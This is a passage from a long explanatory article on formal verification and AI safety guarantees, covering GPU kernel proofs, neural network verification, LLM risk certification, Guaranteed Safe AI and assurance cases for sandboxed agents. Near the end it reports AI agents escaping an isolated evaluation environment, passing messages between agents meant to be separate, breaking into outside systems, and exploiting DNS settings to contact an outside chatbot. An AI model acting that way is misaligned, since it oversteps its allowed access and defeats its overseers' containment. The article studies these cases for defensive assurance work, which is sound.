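Vu and Tan judge that comparing outputs within a tolerance would catch only 47 of these bugs, even if every possible input were tested. But some of their proofs compare a kernel with itself in another configuration, and these could miss a mistake that both configurations share.

In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write the equivalence proofs in Lean. As in the Signal project, the agents can't change the theorem. But an agent also writes the Lean description of the PyTorch reference, which the researchers test but don't prove correct.

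LARK verified nine of ten kernels adapted from popular libraries. It rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel, because one thread reads a memory cell while another may be writing to it. The kernel discards the value it reads, so the race is harmless and comparing outputs could not reveal it. LARK also rejected all 42 kernels in which the researchers had planted faults.

Nine of the ten adapted kernels differ in meaning from the originals in some respect, for instance by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The proofs also require a lot of computation, at 62 to 529 million input tokens per verified kernel.

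An earlier system, *ProofWright* (2025), took only about three minutes per kernel. It proved memory safety and freedom from data races for 74% of a set of AI-written kernels, but proved equivalence only for some kernels that process each element separately.

### Real numbers and machine numbers

Volta, Dirigo, RACER and LARK all do their algebra with exact real numbers. A GPU rounds after almost every operation. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

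$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0 \qquad\qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1$$

Over the real numbers both expressions equal 1, and any of these tools would treat them as the same.

RACER uses real arithmetic because fast kernels divide a long sum among many threads, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Driscoll and colleagues point out that a checker that required identical floating-point results would probably reject many heavily optimised kernels. Real arithmetic also separates rounding from mistakes in the formula, even those with small effects, so RACER can catch a wrong sign that tests with a tolerance miss.

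But a valid proof that two programs are equal over the reals can miss a serious failure in one of them. For the scores 100 and 0, the simple version of softmax computes *e*^100, about 2.7 × 10^43, which is far above the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10^38. The result overflows to infinity, and infinity divided by infinity gives NaN, the code for an undefined result. The version that subtracts the larger score first correctly returns 1 for the score of 100.

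A proof could instead put a limit on the rounding error. For a sum of *n* numbers in any order, a standard bound is roughly

$$|\text{computed} - \text{exact}| \;\le\; (n-1)\cdot 2^{-24}\cdot \sum_{i}|x_i|$$

for 32-bit numbers. For the three numbers in the example above, this allows an error of about 24, although the true answer is 1. Driscoll and colleagues consider such worst-case bounds too loose to be useful for reordered tensor computations.

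Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, instead prove exact equality in 32-bit arithmetic. They gave language models 30 benchmark problems and up to five valid attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 produced kernels with an equivalence proof for all 30, and 22 of these also passed a separate check for memory safety and data races. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 18 and 11.

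The proofs detected differences that would not exist in real-number arithmetic. One kernel was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero, but it left negative zero, a separate value in floating-point arithmetic, unchanged. In a softmax kernel, GPT-5.6 Terra used a maximum function that ignores NaN, while the reference passes NaN on. The checker rejected all five of the model's attempts.

Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function that is the same in both programs. The equality holds whatever that function is, but it may fail if the reference runs on a CPU and the kernel on a GPU, because different chips and libraries round exponentials differently. The proofs also apply to a sequential translation of each kernel, which the researchers assume is correct. Since the specification includes the order of additions, the method suits simple kernels better than the fastest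 ones, though the researchers weren't aiming for speed.

### What would have caught the three bugs

Equivalence with exact top-k would be the wrong specification for approximate top-k, which may leave out unlikely tokens. A better one is that the most probable token always survives:

$$\arg\max_i\, p_i \;\in\; \text{top-}k(p)$$

Here *p* is the list of probabilities, and ties need a separate rule. Proving this property for the compiled code, at every batch size in use, would have ruled out losing the top token. Anthropic has since switched to exact top-k, which is easier to specify because the result must be the *k* largest values.

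None of the tools above could have produced that proof. The kernel checkers work on GPU code, and the fault was in code for TPUs. Volta also excludes top-k kernels, because the steps they take depend on the data, and LARK doesn't accept bf16. A proof using real arithmetic would have missed the older precision bug. Volta treats a conversion between floating-point formats as no change, so 0.4005 and 0.4004 in the earlier example would be the same number.

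A compiler fault could also occur below the level that the tools examine. Volta, Dirigo and RACER analyse PTX, the lowest-level GPU language that NVIDIA documents publicly. Their proofs don't cover the next step, in which NVIDIA's own software translates PTX into machine code.

Proofs about kernels wouldn't have prevented the routing bug or the wrong setting on the TPU servers. A correct kernel on the wrong server still gives the user a worse answer. Engineers could specify and prove a routing rule separately, but the proof would apply to the running system only if the load balancer's settings matched its assumptions.

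Tests on the live system exercise the real chips, settings and routing together. Anthropic now runs quality evaluations continuously in production and tests for unexpected characters when it deploys new code. It has also developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

Live tests work best when they check something specific. If 0.8% of conversations go to the wrong servers, a test that records which server answered has a 99% chance of catching at least one misrouted conversation in a sample of 575 independent ones. The test based on average scores in the earlier example needed 250,000 questions. For top-k, engineers could recompute a sample of live results on an ordinary processor, where Anthropic's test case for the bug gave the right answer. They would have to collect the sample under normal conditions, because turning on debugging tools could make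 the fault disappear.

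## The neural network itself, and proposals to prove a whole AI system safe

A correct kernel computes what the network's weights specify, but the weights may still produce a bad answer. A trained network is a fixed formula made of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, so a tool can prove properties of it without trying every input. Researchers do this for fairly small networks, and some want to prove that a whole AI system is safe in the world where it acts.

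### Small changes to one input

The property that researchers prove most often is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input *x* if its answer stays the same for every input within a distance ε of *x*. For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single colour value:

$$\forall x':\; \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x)$$

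Colour values normally have 256 levels. With ε = 2/255, each value can move up or down by up to two levels, a change people barely notice. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it has up to 5^3,072 such variations, far too many to test.

Local robustness doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a tool can prove robustness.

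### Calculating with ranges

The simplest proof method, interval propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range. Take a single unit that computes

$$y = \max(0,\, a - b)$$

with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible difference is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both are positive, so the maximum changes nothing and *y* lies in [0.1, 0.5]. The tool repeats this for every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the original class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the network is robust at that input.

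The ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Suppose *x* lies in [0, 1] and some unit computes *x* − *x*. The answer is always 0. Interval propagation treats the two copies of *x* as unrelated and gets

$$[0,1] - [0,1] = [0-1,\; 1-0] = [-1, 1]$$

All the units in a layer depend on the same inputs, so this error occurs throughout a network and tends to grow with each layer. The error prevents the tool from proving many true properties, but it never causes the tool to prove a false one.

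One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces. Splitting it into [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] shrinks the bound on *x* − *x* to [−0.5, 0.5], and using 32 pieces shrinks it to about ±0.03. This works for networks with a few inputs, but halving the range of each of an image's 3,072 values would give 2^3,072 pieces.

The best tools instead record how each unit depends on the inputs, so that *x* − *x* cancels to 0. They can't do this exactly for the maximum function, so they enclose it between straight lines. For *z* between −1 and 1, for example, max(0, *z*) is at least 0 and at most (*z* + 1)/2. If the result is still too loose, the tool considers positive and negative *z* separately, since the function is a straight line in each case. Each split can double the number of cases, which is why large networks are hard to verify.

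### The 2026 competition

Developers of these tools compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 3,373 problems in the main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

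Its results on six of the benchmarks show the range of networks and properties:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Paraphrases get the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about turning advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
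| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 photographs | 138 million | Local robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% applies to problems that people chose with the tools' abilities in mind, so it can't be taken as a success rate for neural networks in general. The largest network looks easy to verify partly because some of its properties let only one pixel change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder. The ones in the competition are nearly a million times smaller than a 70-billion-parameter language model, and their designers had cut the number of layers to make them easier to verify.

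The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code.

Verifiers can be wrong. One entrant gave 955 incorrect or unsupported answers because of a late bug, and two others gave 94 and 58. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a benchmark built with hidden counterexamples to catch unsound tools. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool that came tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 problems, against 123 for the winner. Nobody found a counterexample, but the designers had filtered out the images with easily found ones. The results don't show whether the tool was better at this task or unsound. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program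 can check.

Many of the verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, and none of their results cover errors in the code that runs the network, such as the compiler bug that dropped Claude's most probable token.

### The next photograph

A robustness proof at *x* covers only the small box of inputs around *x*. If someone photographs the same stop sign from one step further left, most pixels change by more than two levels. The new photograph is outside the box, so the network may misread it even though the proof is valid.

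More samples hardly help. At ε = 2/255, the boxes around 10,000 test images contain less than one in 10^5,000 of all possible 32-by-32-pixel images. This fraction exaggerates the problem because nearly all possible images are noise, but almost every photograph the network will receive is also outside the boxes.

Certified accuracy is therefore a statistic about a sample. One network that Ladner and colleagues describe labels 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness at ε = 2/255 for 66.0%. New images from the same source should give a similar share, but images from a different camera may not. For a comparable network trained for ε = 8/255, the figures drop to 57.2% and 35.5%, so stronger guarantees came with a much less accurate classifier. An operator could instead run the verifier on each new image as it arrives, but that would usually be too slow. The verifier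 had up to 1,000 seconds per image and still timed out on 658 images for the first network.

Some proofs cover every relevant input. The control-system benchmark requires its property to hold throughout a bounded set of states, not only near recorded examples. Its networks have two to six inputs, such as positions and speeds, and an engineer can write down which combinations are dangerous.

### Why a safe answer has no formula

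Text has no measure of distance that works like a change in brightness. "Take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" differ by one character and should get different responses, while two paraphrases may share hardly any words and should get the same one. The sentence benchmark therefore turns each sentence into 30 numbers and draws a box around a group of paraphrases. The classifier, which might need to recognise when users ask whether they're talking to a robot, must give every point in the box the same label. But a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it.

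A chatbot or an agent is harder to prove safe because someone has to define which of its answers are safe. Whether instructions for mixing two chemicals are harmful depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) accept in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. The PocketFlow proof avoids the problem by letting the model return anything and restricting only what the framework does with the output.

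Wadhwa and colleagues replace the missing definition with an oracle, which here means a program that reads a finished response and accepts or rejects it. One of their oracles looks for email addresses from a leaked collection, another applies rules for detecting insecure code, and a third uses a toxicity classifier. Every guarantee is relative to the oracle, so a polite and accurate recipe for a poison would pass the toxicity test.

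### Bounding one prompt's responses

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. BEAVER calculates lower and upper bounds on the total probability of the responses the oracle accepts. It explores the most probable unfinished text first and keeps track of what it hasn't explored.

Suppose a prompt asks for Jane's email address, and for simplicity an address is a single token. The model's first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.7, Jane's leaked address with probability 0.2, and something else with probability 0.1. No response is finished yet, so the bounds are 0 and 1.

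BEAVER continues from "Sorry" and finds that the model stops there with probability 0.9. The complete response "Sorry" therefore has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The oracle accepts it, which raises the lower bound to 0.63. BEAVER then continues from the address, where the model stops with probability 0.75. That response has probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the oracle rejects it, so the upper bound falls to 0.85:

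$$0.63 \;\le\; \Pr(\text{oracle accepts the response}) \;\le\; 0.85$$

The gap of 0.22 is the probability of everything unexplored. The bounds are sound, so the true probability always lies between them, and further exploration can only narrow the gap. In their experiments, Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below 0.9, so this prompt is already known to be risky. A prompt that counts as safe under this threshold may still produce an unacceptable response as often as one time in ten.

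They compared BEAVER with a method that draws random responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. That method is also sound, but drawing the same response again adds nothing to the total. Across five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky on the toxicity task as the sampling method did, with less than a quarter of the computation. Each prompt took about two minutes.

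BEAVER can handle these models, which are far larger than the networks in the competition, because it only runs them and reads off their probabilities, without analysing the weights. However, it works for one exact prompt at a time and for short responses, at most 32 tokens in these experiments. If the most probable token always has a probability of 0.9, the most probable response of 32 tokens has a probability of about 3%. For 1,000 tokens it is around 10^−46, so no single response can change either bound noticeably. The bounds also apply only at temperature 1, the setting that uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and calculating them requires access to those probabilities.

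Wadhwa and colleagues also applied BEAVER to two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled the reasoning and calculated bounds for the answers that followed. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security rules, the answer was still certified as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. A monitor that checked only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

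### From one prompt to many

Extending the result beyond single prompts requires choosing a distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues combined ordinary requests with system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and drew 300 combinations at random for each task. BEAVER certified 155 of the 300 secure-code prompts (52%) as risky for Llama-3.3-70B. From this they calculated, with 95% confidence, that at least 46% of all the combinations are risky.

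The bound for each of the 300 prompts is certain, given the oracle and the settings, but the 46% is uncertain because an unlucky draw could contain too many risky prompts. The method limits the chance of such a draw to at most about one in twenty. The 46% also depends on the chosen combinations, most of which an ordinary user would never type.

Other certifiers rely on sampling throughout. *C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies a model together with its guardrails. It tests the combination on *N* calibration prompts and calculates a limit on the risk that holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*. If none of the calibration prompts leads to an unsafe response, its formula reduces to

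$$\hat{r} = 1 - \delta^{1/N}$$

For 1,000 prompts and *δ* = 0.05, the limit is 0.3%. As with Cedar's differential tests, the limit applies only to inputs drawn from the tested distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who tries thousands of phrasings until one works.

Long conversations weaken such guarantees further. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.99 whatever came before, the guaranteed probability that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe is only 0.99^50, or about 0.61. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this by grouping similar stages of a conversation into modes and bounding the turns within a mode separately from the moves between modes.

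The guarantees in this and the preceding sections on networks rest on different assumptions about inputs:

| Result | Can chance make it wrong? | Distribution it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness proof | No | None, but it covers only one small box |
| BEAVER for one prompt | No | None for prompts; the model's own probabilities for responses |
| BEAVER for many prompts | Yes, at most 5% of the time at 95% confidence | A stated distribution of prompts |
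| *C-SafeGen* | Yes, with probability at most *δ* | Future prompts like the calibration prompts |

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A much more ambitious proposal is to prove something about the consequences of an AI system's actions. David Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

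The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. With a set 𝒲 of possible world models and a specification *S*, a guarantee of the second kind might have the form

$$\forall W \in \mathcal{W}:\; \Pr_W(\text{the system violates } S) \le p$$

The world model does the same job as the environment model in a component proof, but it may have to include machines, people and the weather. It can be incomplete, but Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover the future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution by allowing for more outcomes than can really happen.

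Suppose a warehouse robot must never be moving when it touches a person. The robot travels at 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop. The world model assumes people can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. While the robot brakes, it covers at most half a metre and a person at most one metre. A robot that starts braking before anyone comes within 1.5 metres therefore satisfies the rule. The proof covers every path people might take within the assumed speed limit and requires no theory of why they take it.

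If somebody runs at 5 metres per second or a sensor misses a person behind a shelf, the world model is wrong and the guarantee fails, even though the mathematics is still correct.

### Objections about the physical world

Critics of the proposal accept that formal verification is useful for software but doubt that it can provide strong guarantees about the physical world any time soon. One of their examples is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its software for internal errors, but the check didn't cover the landing or the possibility of a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only around a fifth of the failure risk to software.

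Many of the threats people worry about most are far harder to model than a landing. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, we might have to predict its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the body's starting state in enormous detail. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, it is unclear whose minds the model should include.

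The problem also arises when everything is digital. Suppose an agent is allowed to send ordinary requests to other companies' servers but must never damage those servers. One server runs an old database with an undiscovered bug that can be triggered by a particular series of harmless-looking requests. To rule this out, the world model would have to contain the other companies' software, including its undiscovered bugs.

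Finally, a customer who receives a proof about a machine has to know that the proof describes the machine they are using. Checking this could mean taking the machine apart, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't check at all.

### The replies

Some defenders think the critics chose the hardest version of each problem. For example, engineers could build a synthesizer that provably refuses to make certain known pathogens without having to prove that every DNA sequence is harmless. This narrower proof would help only against the listed pathogens, but it would still be valuable.

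Proponents also point out that engineers can design a system to be easy to verify. seL4's developers did this by keeping their kernel small. Some programs and machines are impossible to analyse, but that doesn't matter if nobody uses them for dangerous tasks. This approach helps less during a long transition in which most equipment is old and unverified.

The two sides disagree more sharply about physics. Some proponents argue that the known laws cover everything in daily life and that engineers already have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits. The critics answer that engineers rarely derive these models from the basic laws, and instead measure how materials behave, use approximations that work for one purpose, and add a safety margin for the rest. A proof based on such a model can be no more reliable than the measurements behind it.

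Proponents expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and the recent work by Anthropic and Google DeepMind supports this. Critics had mostly accepted that point already. They think the bottleneck is the world model and the specification, and faster proving doesn't help establish facts about the world, such as whether people in a warehouse ever run.

Some proponents mainly want to protect infrastructure from a powerful AI, rather than prove that the AI's behaviour is safe. They want software that has no security holes and hardware that enforces limits on how it is used. Their critics reply that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure, for example by building its own. These critics are disputing how much protection proofs about infrastructure provide, not whether such proofs are possible.

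### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme originally directed by Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 with the aim of showing that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees. The hope was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

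In November 2025 the programme cancelled a strand of research that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million for that strand went into the tools instead.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann writes that the programme also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now concentrates on making society more resilient. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser.

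ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now puts cybersecurity first. According to the programme's page, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, but the first-round projects continue, including one on supply chains for medicines.

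World models are still part of the programme. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks, and hopes to apply it later to energy grids and medical devices. The programme ends in late 2027, so others would have to do much of this work.

The new priorities move ARIA towards the kind of proof that its critics already accept. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not to the critics' argument, but the revised plan takes up several of the problems they raised. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She also lists knowing whether a proof belongs to the system in question as an open problem for outsiders.

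### How cautious can a world model be?

Both sides accept proofs about components and agree that these proofs depend on a model of the component's surroundings. They disagree about how far engineers can extend that model and still call the result a guarantee.

Software runs in a largely man-made environment. A processor, for example, comes with a manual, and engineers can run millions of tests to compare the real chip with its formal description. Formal descriptions of people, diseases and societies have to be written without a manual, and the rare events that matter most are the hardest to test.

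Proponents rely on caution to close this gap. The world model doesn't need to be accurate if it covers everything that can happen, even if it also includes things that can't. But too much caution can stop a system from doing useful work. To allow for a sprinter at 10 metres per second, the warehouse robot would have to stop whenever anyone came within 5.5 metres, and in a busy warehouse it would hardly move. Each application needs a model that is cautious enough to be true and still permits useful work. One probably exists for the robot. For a chatbot that talks to millions of people, a model in which any sentence might persuade someone to do anything would rule out every answer.

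Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and raising an alarm when observations don't fit the world model. This could work well for the robot, because a sensor that detects someone running can trigger an early stop. It would help less with an AI system that publishes the design of a pathogen, because nobody can take the design back once the alarm sounds.

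## Combining proofs and tests in an assurance case

A company that wants to deploy an agent has to judge the whole system, but it will rarely have proofs about more than a few components. For the rest it has test results, expert opinion and assumptions. An assurance case combines all of this into one argument that outsiders can check. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses that term for frontier AI.

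### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) builds an assurance case from claims, evidence and argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence, such as a measurement or an experiment, justifies a claim directly. Each step of the argument derives a claim from evidence or from smaller claims, and the final step derives a top claim about the whole system.

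Suppose an agent may write files only inside the folder `/work`. The top claim is that the agent never changes a file anywhere else. A smaller claim, supported by a machine-checked proof, is that the gate, the component that approves or rejects writes, approves only paths inside `/work`. The top claim follows only if every write goes through the gate, so the step from the smaller claim to the top claim needs its own justification. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls a statement that justifies such a step a side claim.

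A defeater is a reason part of the argument might fail. Some defeaters contradict a claim, as when a log shows that the agent wrote to `/home`. Others undercut the reasoning without showing that the claim is false. For example, a clean log is poor evidence if it leaves out files written by programs that the agent started. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends looking for both kinds and writing counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion, because engineers tend to be biased in favour of their own system.

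In Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), engineers search systematically for defeaters and record how they answered each one. They can refute a defeater, change the system to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this method to the claim that monitoring detects all new kinds of cyberattack within one day. The paper treats the remaining doubt as minor because that doubt concerns how fast the monitoring works, not whether it works. It also notes that the method sets no threshold for how strong the evidence must be, so two careful reviewers can accept the same facts and still disagree about deployment.

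Bloomfield and Rushby list three properties to verify about software. Intent means that the specification matches the requirements. Correctness means that the program matches the specification. Innocuity means that code not needed to meet any requirement, such as the unused part of a library, does no harm. A proof about the gate establishes correctness, but many of the bugs researchers found in verified systems were failures of intent or innocuity.

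### Why testing can't supply very high confidence

Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that lifetime at 10^8 to 10^9 flights of about 90 minutes, which gives a limit of about one failure in 10^9 hours.

Suppose engineers test a system for *n* hours without a failure and know nothing else about it. The chance that it survives another *n* hours is then only about 50%. One way to derive this is to treat every hourly failure probability *p* as equally likely beforehand:

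$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{2n}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

Confidence in 10^9 hours of operation would therefore take around 10^9 hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

Aircraft still get certified, because engineers know a lot about how they work before testing starts. Suppose that analysis has made them 95% sure that a system has no dangerous faults. If it does have one, let *x* be the chance that it survives *n* hours of testing anyway. Once it has passed the test, the chance that it survives another 10*n* hours is

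$$\frac{0.95 + 0.05\,x^{11}}{0.95 + 0.05\,x}$$

Whatever *x* is, this never falls below about 96%. Without the prior knowledge, the earlier reasoning gives about 9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby combine this calculation with gradual deployment. In its first year, a new aircraft type might fly 10^5 hours in total, which requires only 10^4 hours of testing. Ten test systems could complete that in six weeks. The first year's flights then count as evidence for the second year's.

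The calculation depends on the 95%, which comes from understanding why the system works. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the method can be used for one. A proof about a small component can provide this kind of prior knowledge, but only about that component.

### Guarding the learned part

Their solution is to trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can analyse thoroughly. In one of their examples, an AI system flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if it strays. The safety argument therefore doesn't depend on any assumption about how the AI system flies. The PocketFlow proof is similar in that it allows the model to return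 any action.

This works only if the guard can detect danger without a neural network of its own. A guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of pedestrians. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In the six seconds before the impact, the car's software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never determined where she was heading. A braking rule that had been proved correct would have received the same inconsistent information.

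File permissions are a much easier case, because the operating system can determine which folder a file is in. A rule against writing anything misleading inside `/work` would need a guard that can assess what the text means, and would face the same difficulty as the car.

Engineers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, so it doesn't need to recognise other traffic. Engineers could similarly give an agent a separate disk that contains only the files it may change.

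### The workspace case

In the agent's pipeline, a parser turns the model's text into a typed action, such as a write request with a path and contents. The gate checks the action, and a small program called the writer carries it out. The proof covers the gate:

$$\forall a:\; \text{gate approves } a \;\Rightarrow\; \text{path}(a) \text{ lies inside } \texttt{/work}$$

The top claim also needs five assumptions, each with its own evidence:

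| Assumption | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no other route to the disk | Operating-system permissions, attempts to get round the gate | An approved tool saves files itself |
| The parser passes on one typed action, and the writer carries out that action | A proof or fuzzing of the parser, a review of the interface | The writer parses the original text again |
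| The compiler and runtime preserve the proved behaviour | A proof about the machine code, tests under low memory | The gate crashes and the write goes ahead |
| The policy expresses what people meant | Review by someone who didn't write it, planted bugs | A file in `/work` controls a program outside it |
| The deployed version is the proved one | A cryptographic hash checked at start-up | An operator changes a setting |

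The need to rule out other routes has already arisen in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The models had access to Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. They wrote files to it, used it to pass messages between agents that were meant to be separate, and reached the internet through it. They then broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. A proof that a different network gate blocked every forbidden connection would have remained true throughout.

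Having the operating system deny every write except those by the writer is safer than relying on a list of the agent's tools, because it also blocks routes that nobody thought to list. The argument then depends on the operating system's kernel enforcing this rule, and the assurance case should include that as a claim.

For parsing, the top claim requires only that the gate and the writer interpret each request the same way. If the parser garbles a path, the gate checks the garbled path and the writer uses it, so the file still ends up inside `/work`. The agent may do its job badly, but the top claim holds. The claim can fail if the gate and the writer interpret the same request differently, as two JSON parsers can when a name appears twice in an object.

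A path's destination can also change between the check and the write. For example, the gate might approve `/work/reports/may.txt`, but before the writer opens the file, another of the agent's tools replaces the folder `reports` with a link to `/home`. The text of the path is the same, but it now leads to `/home/may.txt`. Linux can open a file only if its path never leaves a given folder, which combines the check and the opening in one operation.

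For the compiler and runtime, engineers should test what happens when the gate fails. They can stop it in the middle of a request, or leave it without memory, and confirm that no write goes through. An overflow in Lean's runtime, found during the lean-zip experiment, shows that code outside the theorem can fail in such conditions.

The policy may be the hardest assumption to support. Suppose a nightly maintenance job runs every script in `/work` with full access to the machine. The agent writes a script there, which the gate correctly allows, and at midnight the script deletes files in `/home`. Whether the agent "wrote outside its workspace" is debatable, but the owner certainly wanted to prevent the deletion. Reviewers are more likely to notice this problem by asking what else uses the folder than by studying the formula.

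A hash shows that the running program matches the proved one. The hash must also cover the settings, because if an operator sets the workspace to `/`, every path on the machine lies inside it.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose the agent also runs in a sandbox that makes everything outside `/work` read-only. The team hasn't proved anything about the sandbox but can test it. They switch off the gate, so that only the sandbox can stop a write, and run 3,000 trials in which the agent requests a forbidden write. The sandbox blocks all of them.

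As with Cedar's differential tests, a sandbox that fails on a share *p* of such requests has a chance of (1 − *p*)^3000 of passing 3,000 independent trials. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

The team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure would have raised the bound to about 0.16%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

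The trials have to resemble the forbidden requests that the agent will make, so ordinary tasks are a poor substitute. If the agent attempts a forbidden write in one task out of 10,000, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 tasks contain no such attempt, and the sandbox would then pass without having blocked anything. The trials also have to be independent, because repeating one request 3,000 times mostly shows how the sandbox handles that request.

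An attacker violates both conditions. If the sandbox mishandles one odd sequence of characters that appears in one in a million representative requests, it has a 99.7% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. But an attacker can try variations on their own copy of the software, learn from each failed attempt and, once they find the sequence, make the sandbox fail on every request they send. The 0.1% estimate was correct for the tested distribution but doesn't apply to the attacker's requests.

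The model may do the searching itself. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent on a training task to search for information used a weakness in its environment's DNS settings to send questions to an outside chatbot, which the designers hadn't allowed for.

### Two protections that must both fail

With the gate back on, a forbidden write has to get past both the gate and the sandbox. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the two failure rates. Some requests are harder than others, and both protections may fail on the same ones. For example, two teams can easily both forget about symbolic links. Showing by testing that failures are independent is as impractical as testing for a rate of one failure in 10^9 hours.

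*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to avoid this problem for a pair in which one protection is simple enough that it might be perfect. *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* (Rushby) defines perfect software as software that never fails the critical claims of the assurance case, however long it runs. Engineers can't be certain that a gate is perfect, but they can assign a probability that it is.

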